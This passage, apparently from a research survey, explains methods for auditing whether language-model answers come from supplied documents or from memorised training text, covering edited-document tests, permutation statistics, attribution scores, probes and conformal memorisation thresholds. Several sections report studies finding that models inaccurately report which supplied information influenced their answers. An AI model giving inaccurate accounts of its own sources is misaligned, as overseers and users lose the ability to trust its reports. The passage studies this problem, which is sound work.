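Suppose the altered copy changes a year from 1987 to 1984. If the model outputs 1984 in 17 of the 20 runs with that copy, and never in the runs without it, the year came from the document in those 17. If it outputs 1987 in two runs with the altered copy, that year probably came from memory, because the copy no longer contains it. Refusals and remarks that sources disagree belong in a third group.

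*RAG-Stress* (2026) applies this design to five commercial models. The original and edited passages differ only in the statement containing the answer, and for open questions the edit replaces the answer with a name or other item of the same type. The models also answer the questions without documents, and one measure covers only the questions that a model answered correctly in that baseline, which excludes facts it did not know.

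The same method can test wording. For the news article with the 60 copied words, the auditor could replace several words in the passage with synonyms and ask for the main points again. If the synonyms appear in the output, the model copied them from the article. If the model restores the original words, it probably remembered them, unless they were the more natural choice.

The control copy is necessary because models sometimes change their answers after any edit. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrases, the first result would have looked like sensitivity to gender. In later experiments, Yang and colleagues made each paraphrase change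 the same share of tokens as the real edit.

The risk is smaller in the bridge example, because a paraphrase is unlikely to make the model write 1984. It is greater in the wording test if the auditor counts any departure from the original 60 words, since a harmless edit might also cause one. Counting only the planted synonyms avoids most of the problem.

### How often models follow the document

Jeripity Venkata tested five models on 450 questions, such as who directed a film. In one version, each prompt had one confident false sentence followed by the question. In another, the model first answered from memory and then saw the false sentence in the next turn, with a note that a new source disagreed.

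| Model | Correct with no document | Followed the false sentence | Followed it after first giving its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% |

The rates in the third column are high partly because the models could not answer many of the questions correctly on their own. But some models also had high rates on questions they had answered correctly. In a version where the prompt restated the model's earlier answer, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence on 98% of these questions, Gemini on 96%, Claude on 93%, DeepSeek on 78% and Llama on 57%.

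Models were less likely to follow a false sentence they were given when the fact was well known and they had already answered the question. After it had answered, Claude followed the false sentence on 95% of questions about the most obscure subjects and 72% of those about the most famous. An auditor who tests only obscure details will therefore measure a higher rate of document use than one who tests famous ones.

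Instructions had the largest effect. On 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata told the models either to answer only from the document or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. Every model followed the false sentence essentially every time under the first instruction. Under the second, the rate fell to 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for Claude and 12% for Gemini, but only to 51% for Llama and 71% for DeepSeek. Because instructions can greatly change how much a model appears to rely on its document, an auditor who wants to know how a deployed system behaves has to leave the operator's hidden instructions and the user's request unchanged.

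Telling a model to use its own knowledge doesn't always work this well. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) gave GPT-5.2 multiple-choice questions with the same kind of instruction. It answered 89.2% correctly when the passage agreed with that knowledge, but 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted it. They used whole passages where Jeripity Venkata used single sentences, and they tested a different model, so either difference might explain why the instruction worked less well.

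Small changes in a question's wording can reverse the result. *Memory vs. Context?* gave models a false statement about a country's capital and then asked for the capital in five ways. Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer in 0% of cases when the prompt used a plain question-and-answer form, and in 95% when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name. These were raw text completions, not chat requests, so the numbers may not carry over to a chatbot. Because a model's preference for memory or documents is not fixed, an audit should try several wordings.

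Conflicts seem to matter less when the task is to write up supplied data. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) gave models true and false facts as structured data to turn into text. The main judge, itself a language model, rated the texts from false facts only 0.05 points less faithful on a five-point scale. With another judge model, the effect was three to four times as large. Such differences may arise because judge models use their own knowledge. Sun and colleagues saw GPT-4o, acting as a judge, mark an answer wrong because it disagreed with the facts, although it matched the passage. A plain text search is a safer way to count how often a planted date or name appears in the output.

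### Whether the edit changes the preference

Altering the document is meant to show which source the model relies on, but the edit can itself affect that, partly through how plausible it is. When GPT-5.2 was supposed to answer from its own knowledge, its accuracy was 33.7% with a plausible contradiction in the passage and 71.8% with an implausible one. Sun and colleagues give the example of the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, for which the gravity of Mars is a plausible false cause and a dance party is an implausible one. Changing 1987 to 1687 would be as implausible as the dance party. The effect of plausibility varied by task. When Sun and colleagues told models to answer only from the passage, the models showed no strong preference for plausible contradictions.

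A false statement can also influence a model more than a true one. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) put an irrelevant statement before a question about which continent Greece is in. The statement that Japan is in Africa raised the model's score for "Africa" much more than the statement that Japan is in Asia raised its score for "Asia". If this carries over to relevant documents, an altered copy may influence the model more than the original did, and the test would then overstate how much the model relied on the original.

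The rest of the document also affects whether a model uses an altered answer. Jeripity Venkata contrasts two earlier experiments. Longpre and colleagues (2021) swapped names in existing passages, and models still gave their memorised answers about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent new passages that argued for the false answer, and models gave that answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to details left around a swapped name that still fit the original, which the model can detect. He did not test this himself, and the two experiments also used different models.

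*Memory vs. Context?* provides more direct evidence. All 31 models followed the supplied text more often when a coherent passage of about 120 tokens replaced a bare false statement, with a median rise of 19 percentage points. Repetition also helps, so coherence may not be the whole explanation. When the prompt stated the false capital twice, every Pythia model followed it in 85% to 97% of cases. For the bridge, an altered copy that gives the year six times could therefore produce a different result from one that gives it once, even if both are consistent.

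Researchers disagree about which memorised facts a model is most likely to repeat when the supplied document contradicts them. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are less likely to follow the document when the fact changes over time or is disputed, and that this predicts their behaviour better than the fact's popularity does. Jeripity Venkata found instead that popularity predicted whether models followed the document, while the number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry, his measure of changeability, did not. His questions were mostly about stable facts, such as those about films and books, where frequent edits need not mean that the fact has changed. The auditor can avoid depending on either result by altering several details of different kinds.

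Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object more generally that experiments of this kind confuse where an answer came from with how a model resolves a conflict. The objection matters less to an operator who only wants to know whether the system would relay a correction.

Testing several edits makes the result less dependent on any one of them. In separate versions of the document, an auditor could change the year by three, change it by ten, and change the architect's name. If the model follows all three edits, an odd feature of one is unlikely to be the reason. If it follows only some, the auditor should report the result for each edit separately, because a single overall rate would hide that difference, which is the most useful finding.

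### Comparing repeated samples

Both kinds of test can work with text alone if the auditor samples enough outputs. Suppose the 60-word passage appears in 18 of 20 runs with the article and 11 of 20 without it. To see whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor pools the 40 outputs, splits them at random into two groups of 20, and repeats this thousands of times. In about 1.5% of splits, the passage appears in at least seven more outputs in the first group than in the second. The article therefore probably made the passage more likely, but the model could produce it from memory about half the time.

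*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a version of the permutation test for outputs that are hard to sort into two groups. The auditor collects an equal number of outputs from the original and changed prompts. A separate model converts each output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the auditor computes the similarity of every pair of embeddings. Pairs of original outputs show how much the answers vary when the prompt stays the same. The test statistic is the difference between their similarities and those of pairs with one output from each prompt, which also reflect any effect of changing the prompt.

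The auditor then shuffles the outputs between the two groups, recomputes the statistic, and calculates

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a statistic at least as large) / (1 + number of shuffles).

A small p means a difference this large would be unusual if the change had no effect. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) uses the same shuffling with another statistic, energy distance, which compares distances between the two groups with distances within each group.

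Similarity of meaning is a poor measure for many audits of memorisation. An embedding model would rate "The bridge opened in 1987" and "The bridge opened in 1984" as nearly identical, so the test could miss the changed year. It could also treat a verbatim passage and a close paraphrase as equivalent. Rauba and colleagues found measures based on shared words less reliable for their purpose because small changes in wording affect them so much, but that sensitivity is useful for detecting verbatim copying. The shuffling works with any measure, so the auditor can instead check for the planted year or measure the longest run of words shared with the article.

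The document may have had an effect even if the result is not statistically significant. If the passage appeared in 18 of 20 runs with the article and 14 of 20 without it, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 12% of the time. Twenty runs per version are too few to detect a fall from 90% to 70% reliably. Rauba and colleagues also found changes harder to detect in longer prompts, which is a problem when the auditor alters one date in a long report. Testing several edits requires more runs, because each edit is another chance of a false positive. With ten edits, the simplest correction requires p below 0.005 for each instead of 0.05.

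## Experiments in which the true source is known

To measure how often a test correctly identifies an answer's source, researchers need answers whose source they already know. A model doesn't return a record of where its words came from, so they have to set up the source in advance. They train a model on chosen documents and hold others back, put false facts in the input, or pick questions that the model can answer from only one source.

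### What each kind of label guarantees

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of documents. A researcher who fine-tunes a model on some passages and holds others back knows which passages were in the fine-tuning data. But the model may not have learned a given passage, and if the passage was also in its input, it may have answered from that copy rather than from memory. A held-back passage may also have been in the pretraining data, which the researcher usually can't check.

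Planting a false fact in the document, such as a changed opening year for the bridge, labels the source more reliably. If the model repeats the false fact only when it is given the document, the answer came from the document. But this method works only when the document disagrees with the model's memory, and that disagreement can change which source the model uses.

Researchers can also make one source unavailable. To force the model to recall a fact, they choose one it knows and delete it from the passage. To force the model to read, they choose a fact it failed to recall and leave it in the passage. A correct answer must then have come from the only available source, unless the model guessed or the recall test missed something it knew. None of the three methods establishes which source the model used when it could have used either.

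### Scoring passages by removing them

Trinh and colleagues used fine-tuning to test context-attribution methods, which score how much each passage in the input contributed to a response. The simplest score is leave-one-out:

score = log P(response | all passages, question) − log P(response | all passages but this one, question).

Random removal, which ContextCite uses, deletes many random combinations of passages and records the probability of the original response each time. It then fits a linear equation to the results and uses each passage's coefficient as its score. A passage's Shapley value is the average change from adding it, taken over every order in which the passages could be added.

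The methods give different scores when passages repeat each other. Suppose two passages both contain the answer, and the response has a probability of 0.90 if at least one of them is present. In the table, the probability without either passage is 0.02 for a model that has not memorised the answer and 0.80 for one that has. Scores are in nats, and each applies to either passage. The random-removal scores leave out the penalty that ContextCite uses to push small coefficients to zero.

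| | Leave-one-out | Random removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer not memorised | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Answer memorised | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Leave-one-out misses both passages because either one is enough to support the response when the other is removed. The other two methods avoid this by also testing the response with both passages removed. None of the three can do the same for memory, which acts like another copy of the passage that the researcher can't delete, so a low score doesn't show whether the model used the passage or recited from memory.

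Trinh and colleagues built WMDP-Cyber++, a benchmark of 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, to see whether the scores could still separate the two sources. For each question, they searched the fine-tuning documents for ten candidate passages of about 500 tokens each and kept the three that GPT-4o rated most relevant. They chose three more passages in the same way from documents they had held back. They then shuffled the six passages and had GPT-4o join them into one continuous document, with instructions to keep every fact and mark where each passage began.

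The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and two Qwen3 models. Fine-tuning raised accuracy without any passages from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for the smaller Qwen3 model. The source test used only questions that a model answered incorrectly from memory before fine-tuning and correctly after it.

The four methods produce scores, so Trinh and colleagues added rules to convert the scores into source labels. AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out, and TokenShapley computes a Shapley-style score from internal states. For these two methods, they counted a passage as context if it had at least one sixth of the total positive score, and as memory otherwise.

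The rule for ContextCite and for TracLLM, which searches long inputs by repeatedly splitting them, also takes account of how well the model can answer with no passages. Let *a* be a passage's score divided by the highest score, with negative scores set to zero, and let *p* be the model's ability to recover the response without context, from 0 to 1. A passage with a positive score counts as context if

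*a* ≥ *p*(1 − *a*), which is the same as *a* ≥ *p*/(1 + *p*).

If the model can fully recover the response from memory, *p* is 1 and a passage must have at least half the highest score to count as context. If six passages score 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, this rule labels the first two as context, while the one-sixth rule labels the first three.

All four methods labelled about half the passages correctly, as guessing would. The best result was 0.52, from TokenShapley on Llama. The choice of threshold does not explain this, because the AUC was also about 0.5 on the two 8B models.

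### What the near-chance result means

The benchmark's labels record which documents a passage came from, not how the model used it. A passage from the fine-tuning data is also in the prompt, so the model may have read it there instead of recalling it. Yu and colleagues point out that a held-out document can also trigger recall if it resembles something in the training data.

A detector that always identified what influenced an answer could therefore still fail this benchmark. Suppose a model answered a question entirely from memory. The detector would correctly label all six passages as memory, and the benchmark would mark three of them wrong. If the model instead took everything from its input, the detector would correctly label all six as context and would again be marked wrong on three. The result shows that the scores can't identify which passages were in the fine-tuning data, but not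 how often they are wrong about what influenced an answer.

The models may also have learned the answers from somewhere other than the passages. Trinh and colleagues describe the questions and correct answers as drawn from the fine-tuning data. If the models trained on those answers directly, they could have learned them without learning anything from the three passages labelled as memory.

Comparing the same passages before and after fine-tuning gives better evidence that memory distorts the scores. The researchers measured how well each method's rankings before and after fine-tuning agreed, giving most weight to the top places. Identical rankings would score about 1, and two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.3. Agreement was between 0.34 and 0.56, so some rankings changed almost as much as they would under random reordering. Fine-tuning may also have changed the models'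 answers, which would affect the rankings.

Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM generally fell after fine-tuning, as expected from the example with two passages, while TokenShapley's barely changed. Trinh and colleagues blame text removal for the failure of all four methods. But their version of TokenShapley compares the internal states of words in the response with those of words in the input, and doesn't rerun the model on shortened text. Text removal therefore can't explain its near-chance result, and the labels are a plausible alternative explanation.

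### Reading the source from internal states

Brink and colleagues avoided ambiguous labels by making only one source available. They started from 20,000 Wikipedia pages and used GPT-4o mini to choose up to three names per passage, such as people or places. They tested whether a model could recall each name without the passage, using a dialogue, a direct question and an unfinished text. If the model produced the name in any of these, they counted it as known.

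If the tested model knew a name, GPT-4o mini deleted every mention of it from the passage, so the tested model had to recall it. If the tested model did not know the name, it was left in the passage and a different name was removed, so that a missing name would not reveal whether the answer came from memory or from the passage. Each passage ended with a cue such as "The [description] is called ...", which the tested model completed. The resulting dataset, AttriWiki, has between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B.

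The researchers recorded each model's internal states as it wrote the answer and trained a probe, a small classifier, to predict the answer's source from those states. They scored the probe with macro-F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false flags and gives the two sources equal weight. A linear probe scored 0.91 to 0.92 at the first word-piece of the answer and 0.94 to 0.96 at the end of the name.

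Classifiers that read only the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.67, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The passages don't state which source the model used, so the classifiers must have relied on differences between the kinds of text in the two groups. For example, passages about famous subjects use different words from those about obscure ones. A text-only test that scored this well on AttriWiki might therefore be detecting the subject's fame.

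Without retraining, the probe was also 92% to over 99% accurate on SQuAD, where the answer is in a supplied paragraph, and WebQuestions, where there is no paragraph. A probe could pass both tests just by detecting whether the prompt contained a paragraph, so Brink and colleagues paired irrelevant paragraphs with questions that the model could answer from memory. The probe still classified 92% of those answers as coming from memory.

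A harder test used unrelated paragraphs that contained the answer. The linear probe's accuracy fell to 72%, and a small neural network's fell to 54%, which is close to guessing. The expected labels are less certain in this test, because the answer's presence in the paragraph may have influenced some of the answers that the researchers labelled as memory.

Accuracy also depended on the subject. When documents contradicted the models' memory, the probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 overall, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for an earlier probe trained on such conflicts. But it scored only 0.37 on Mistral for questions about companies and their products, which Brink and colleagues attribute to a lack of such facts in the training examples.

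When both memory and the passage could supply the answer, the probe attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. Brink and colleagues conclude that the probe detects more than whether the model has stored the fact. This is reasonable, because a probe that only detected stored facts would have attributed these answers to memory. But in the training examples, answers labelled as context always came with a passage that contained the answer, and answers labelled as memory never did. The probe may therefore have learned to detect whether the passage answers the question, regardless of whether the model used it. These cases have no true label, so the 87.1% can't be checked.

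*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) warns that an internal pattern may predict which source a model will follow, and that changing the pattern may change the answer, even if the unaltered model doesn't use the pattern to choose between sources.

The method costs little to run for anyone with the model's parameters. Adding Qwen2.5 7B to the dataset cost $2.33 in calls to GPT-4o mini, and each model needed at most about ten hours on one graphics processor. An auditor with text-only access can't run it, because it uses the model's internal states. Those states can differ between an answer of "Paris" that the model read and one that it recalled, even though the text is identical. The auditor also can't reuse a probe from an open model, because each model needs its own and may need a new one after an update. Only the developer could run such a probe on a closed commercial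 system.

### Asking the model where its answer came from

An auditor who sees only a model's text can ask the model where its previous answer came from. Afendulev and colleagues call the reply a source report and studied what inside the model determines it. They tested OLMo-3-7B, OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on a pool of 155 facts, such as capitals, chemical symbols and book authors. Each model received a one-sentence document, answered a question, and then had to label the source of its answer as "context" or "knowledge".

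A language model stores numerical states for every token it reads or writes and uses them when processing later tokens. A token's states depend on the text before it, so the question "What is the capital of France?" produces different states after a sentence about Paris than after one about snow. The researchers edited the stored states after the model had answered and before they asked it about the source.

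In one experiment, the model read a document saying that the capital of France is Tokyo and answered "Tokyo". The researchers then deleted the document's stored states or replaced them with those of an irrelevant document. None of the four models changed its report of where the answer came from, although all four could quote the replacement document. Adding a supporting document after the model had answered from memory didn't change the report either. The models evidently did not reread the document to decide what to report.

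In another experiment, the researchers paired runs with the same question and answer but different documents. They copied the stored states of the question and answer from one run to the other and left the recipient's document in place. Every report then matched the run the states came from. For example, a model that had answered "Paris" after reading about snow now reported that the answer came from its context. Copying states between runs with the same kind of document changed nothing.

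The results were almost as clear with paragraphs from Wikipedia. After the researchers deleted or replaced a false paragraph, 98.4% to 100% of reports stayed the same. After they copied the question and answer states, 97.2% to 100% of reports followed the copied states.

The report therefore depends on something the model stored while answering. On the two smaller models, Afendulev and colleagues found a direction in these states that also affected the answers. Shifting the states along this direction while the model answered switched the answer to the other source in 51% to 85% of runs, even though the instructions favoured the original source. Random shifts of the same size switched the answer in at most 4.1% of runs in three of the four conditions and 24% in the other. They leave open whether the stored information reflects which source the model used or only which sources were available.

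These experiments don't measure how accurate source reports are. Before editing anything, the researchers kept only runs in which both the answer and the report were what they expected for that kind of document. For example, they excluded a run if the model read about snow, answered "Paris" and reported "context". The filter makes sense because they needed to know what each edit had changed, but it means that every remaining report was correct by the study's own standard before any edits.

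Between 92% and 100% of runs passed the filter, except for OLMo-3-7B with irrelevant facts, where about 81% did. Those figures aren't accuracy rates, because nobody established which source the model had used. For example, when the document said that the capital of France was Paris, the model was expected to report "context" as its source, although it could also have answered from memory.

An auditor can't repeat the experiment through a text interface. If the auditor sends an edited conversation containing a new document and the old answer, the model processes the answer again after the new document and creates new stored states. The finding that edits leave the report unchanged doesn't apply to that case.

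### How accurate the reports are

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy directly. They gave models trivia questions with an answer suggested by the user, and told the models to end each reply by naming any supplied information they had relied on. They also asked each question four times without the suggestion.

A suggestion counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it had the suggestion and at most once in the four runs without it. It counted as not influential if the model rejected it, or gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four runs without it. The remaining cases, where the model gave the suggested answer in two of those four runs, were excluded.

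Eleven leading commercial and open models had balanced accuracies between 0.50, the score for guessing, and 0.66. Balanced accuracy averages the share of influential suggestions that a model credits and the share of other suggestions that it leaves out. Nine of the models credited only 1% to 31% of the suggestions that had influenced them. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but also 65% of those that had not influenced it, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53. GPT-5.5 did better, crediting 55% of the influential suggestions and 23% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.66.

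For the open models studied in more detail, a rule that ignores the report and credits the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scored 0.76 to 0.89. The rule works because models seldom arrive at a wrong suggestion on their own. It does not help when the suggestion is correct and the model may have known the answer, which is the case that resembles doubly available text.

Training can improve the reports. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned four open models to credit a suggestion only when the comparison runs showed that it had changed the answer. Balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. For three of the models, they also measured balanced accuracy on only the answers that agreed with the suggestion, and it ranged from 0.69 to 0.82. Accuracy barely improved for information in the hidden instructions, which the training did not include. An auditor of a commercial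 system would need to know how the developer had trained it before relying on its reports.

Zhou and colleagues count supplied text as influential only if removing it changes the output, so even a perfect report would give the auditor no more information than a context-removal test. When the model could also recite a passage, the correct report under this definition is that it relied on nothing supplied, even if it copied every word. The researchers acknowledge that the model may still have relied internally on text labelled "non-influential".

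A model's report of its source may be reliable immediately after an answer but not ten turns later. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) found that six open models identified sources almost perfectly when tested one item at a time, but that the pattern of accuracy changed when the test came after a delay.

### Asking another model

Some researchers give the document and the answer to a second model, called a judge, and ask whether the answer can be inferred from the document. Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the judge in *From Storage to Access*. They had trained models to add missing facts to a small set of retrieved ones, so that another model could answer a question. They gave GPT-4o the retrieved facts and one added fact. If the added fact did not follow from the retrieved ones, they labelled it "parameter-originated", meaning that it came from memory.

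Across six models, 80.3% to 95.8% of added facts were labelled "parameter-originated". But a fact that doesn't follow from the retrieved ones doesn't necessarily come from memory, because the model may have invented it or taken it from the wording of the question. The label was applied to 95.0% of the facts added by Qwen3-0.6B and 80.3% of those added by the much larger Qwen3-8B. The smaller model probably knows less, and it was the only one whose additions did not reliably improve the answers, so many of its "parameter-originated" facts may be inventions.

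The design also raises the figures. Ying and colleagues removed every retrieved fact that contained the correct answer and kept at most ten of the rest, so an added fact that states the answer is unlikely to follow from those that remain. They also ran a causal test, comparing the second model's answers with and without the added facts. This shows whether those facts helped the second model, but not where the first model got them.

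The judge can be right that the retrieved facts support a statement and still give the wrong source for it. If the retrieved facts imply that a film's director was born in Rome, the judge will label that statement as inferable even if the model recalled it without using them. A better judge would not help, because it would receive the same text whether the model recalled the statement or inferred it.

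A "not inferable" label can be more useful. Suppose an answer correctly names a bridge's architect, but the supplied article neither states nor implies the name. If the name is also missing from the rest of the input, the model must have remembered or guessed it, and a guess is unlikely if the name is obscure. This check needs only text, but it works only for statements that go beyond the document.

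Judges can also help when researchers give a model context that contradicts what it has memorised. In *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026), a Llama 3 8B judge first identified questions that the tested model could answer from memory. It then sorted the answers the model gave with contradictory context by whether they matched the memorised fact, the context or neither. The label indicates the source because the two sources supply different answers, and the judge only had to recognise which one the model gave.

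## Setting thresholds with text the model has never seen

Most auditors can't train a model on chosen documents or read its internal states. They can still compare its outputs on a suspected training text with its outputs on similar text it has never seen, such as an article published after the developer gathered the training data. The model can't have memorised the unseen text, so its outputs on that text show how often ordinary prediction or copying from the prompt produces what looks like recitation.

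### Repeat after me

Comparing against unseen text matters most when the prompt contains the passage. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) uses the example of a chatbot that is given the first sentence of the first Harry Potter book and told to repeat it. The chatbot will do so, but only because the sentence is in the prompt.

Cooper and colleagues told OLMo 2 32B Instruct, a version of OLMo 2 trained to follow instructions, to repeat passages made up of the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia entries. It exactly reproduced 70.1% of the 3,000 passages from its training data and 70.6% of the 3,000 it had never seen, a difference well within sampling error. A researcher who had tested only the training passages might have reported that the model had memorised 70% of them.

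Less obviously flawed methods can fail for the same reason. One published method searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a target sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt has fewer tokens than the sentence. Using a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained. This prompt contained several words from Brunson's remark.

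Earlier researchers dealt one at a time with the ways a model can produce a text without having memorised it. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) used only short prefixes, which ruled out prompts that ask the model to repeat a text they contain. Its method still produced false positives, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, and filtered them by checking whether the text was also predictable to a smaller model or easy to compress with a file-compression program. Comparing the results with those for unseen text makes these separate fixes unnecessary, because anything that makes a text easy to produce without memory should make similar unseen text easy to produce too.

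### A threshold from matched controls

Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a conformal test, which judges a new score by its rank among earlier ones. The unseen texts are matched controls, meaning non-members that resemble the tested text in source, format, length and style. The test has five steps:

1. Choose the candidates, which are the texts to test, and *N* matched controls.
2. Choose a target false-positive rate, and settle the prompts and the scoring method before scoring anything.
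3. Score every text in the same way. The usual score is the probability that the model continues a text's prefix with its exact suffix.
4. For each candidate, calculate p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (*N* + 1).
5. Claim that the model has memorised the candidate only if p is no higher than the target.

Suppose a publisher has 199 controls and a target of 5%. If nine controls score at least as high as a candidate, p is 10/200, or exactly 5%, and the candidate passes. If ten do, p is 5.5% and it fails. The candidate therefore has to score higher than the tenth-highest control. In general, with *N* controls, the rank of the control that sets the threshold is the target times (*N* + 1), rounded down.

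A target of 0.1% can't be met with 199 controls, because even a candidate that beats all of them has p = 1/200, or 0.5%. The publisher would need at least 999 controls, and with exactly 999 the candidate would have to beat every one.

If the candidate is a non-member chosen by the same rule as the 199 controls, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top ten 5% of the time. This false-positive rate requires only that the scores be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. They don't have to follow a bell curve, and ties only make the test stricter. RePCS relies on a similar idea when it sets its threshold at a percentile of scores from "clean" questions.

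Exchangeability depends on how well the auditor chooses the controls. If the candidates are formulaic match reports and the controls are essays, the controls will score too low and the test will flag reports that the model never saw. If the model was trained on some of the controls, they may score very high and raise the threshold, so the test will miss memorised text. Cooper and colleagues prefer the second error, because researchers in this field generally consider a false claim of memorisation worse than a missed case.

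The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of controls. Cooper and colleagues calculate that with 5,000 controls and a target of 0.1%, the true false-positive rate would be between 0.032% and 0.205% for 95% of the sets an auditor might draw. The auditor can't tell which rate applies to their own set.

The guarantee also does not cover a whole list of candidates at once. A publisher who tests 1,000 articles that the model never saw, at a target of 5%, should expect about 50 false claims. With the simplest correction, keeping the chance of any false claim below 5% across 250 articles would take 4,999 controls. A less strict method limits the expected share of false claims among all claims, which may be enough for a publisher who wants a list of articles to investigate.

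### The Wikipedia results

Cooper and colleagues applied the test to the 5,000 Wikipedia passages they had used to check OLMo 2 32B for exact matches. They used the base version of the model, which continues text and has not been trained to follow instructions. The passages came from entries dated between January 2021 and the model's cutoff in December 2023, and the 5,000 controls came from entries dated 2024.

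The first two rows of the table give the exact-match results. The last two use the probability of the suffix as the score, with a target false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Members reproduced exactly | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor for exact matches | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed to pass at the 0.1% target | 0.95 | 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Members that passed, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

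The false-positive floor is the rate at which the exact-match test flags text that the model can't have memorised. For 50-token suffixes, it is based on a single control that the model reproduced, and that control turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

The last two rows show why short matches are poor evidence. The model can often predict ten tokens of unseen Wikipedia text, so a 10-token suffix passes the threshold only if the model is almost certain of it. At 50 tokens, few controls have an appreciable probability, so a suffix can pass even if the model would produce it only about once in 112,000 attempts. That still requires an average probability of about 0.79 per token, which is high for 50 tokens in a row. The longer suffix gives fewer exact matches but identifies more than twice as much memorised text at the same false-positive rate.

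Shorter suffixes are even worse. With a single token, the model was right for 65% of members and 58% of controls. The gap in exact matches was widest with three tokens, about ten percentage points, but the false-positive rate there was about 22%.

The 50-token threshold is probably too strict. A check found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cutoff, although their entries were dated 2024. Ten of the 12 were among the highest-scoring controls, which set the threshold. Removing the 12 raised the last figure in the table's 50-token column from 0.44% to 3.06% at the lowest false-positive rate the controls allowed, about 0.02%. An auditor therefore can't rely on publication dates alone, particularly for news, where a new article may reuse background paragraphs from an old one.

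### Why 50 tokens

Research on extraction usually requires a match of at least 50 tokens, which Cooper equates to roughly 37 words. The news article's 60 copied words are well above that minimum, and the eight words in which a company declines to comment are far below it.

The convention comes from a few early studies. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* used 50-token windows, but only to find generated text to which the model assigned unusually high probability. Cooper and colleagues trace the exact-match test to two later papers, *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) and *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). According to *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024), the second paper tried prefixes of 50 to 500 tokens and counted a passage as extracted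 if the model produced the next 50. Other researchers have used 32.

The length of a match is a convenient substitute for a calibrated probability. Cooper explains that each added word multiplies the number of ways a sentence could have continued, so accidental matches quickly become rare. This is partly why he disputes a study that counts matches of only five words. But no single minimum length suits all text, because some text is much more predictable than ordinary prose.

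*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) gives examples of text that a model completed after researchers had filtered its training data to remove it. They include the letters of the alphabet, a run of dates and the terms of the first American presidents. Cooper and colleagues object that the filtering left near-copies, which count as members of the training data. Near-copies are a good explanation for the presidents' terms, which appear in a great many documents. Ordinary prediction is a better explanation for the alphabet. Matched controls would correctly identify it as prediction, since the model would complete an alphabetical index published last week just as easily.

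The convention also misses a lot of memorised text. A headline, a telephone number or a line of verse is too short to qualify, even if the model has memorised it. A long passage can fail because of one wrong token. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, Pythia 12B gave the correct token the highest probability for the first 36 tokens of a suffix, but only the second-highest at the 37th. The exact-match test uses only the most probable token at each step, so it counted the passage as not extracted. When tokens were instead drawn at random according to their probabilities, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

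### Later books by the same author

A model's average rate of memorisation across many documents is a poor guide to how much of any one document it has memorised. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of pirated books in its training data, but practically all of George Orwell's *1984*, which is in that collection.

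To measure extraction across a whole book, they used overlapping 100-token windows, starting a new one every ten characters. For each window, they computed the probability of the model producing the last 50 tokens given the first 50. They counted the last 50 tokens as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, a fixed threshold chosen to be cautious.

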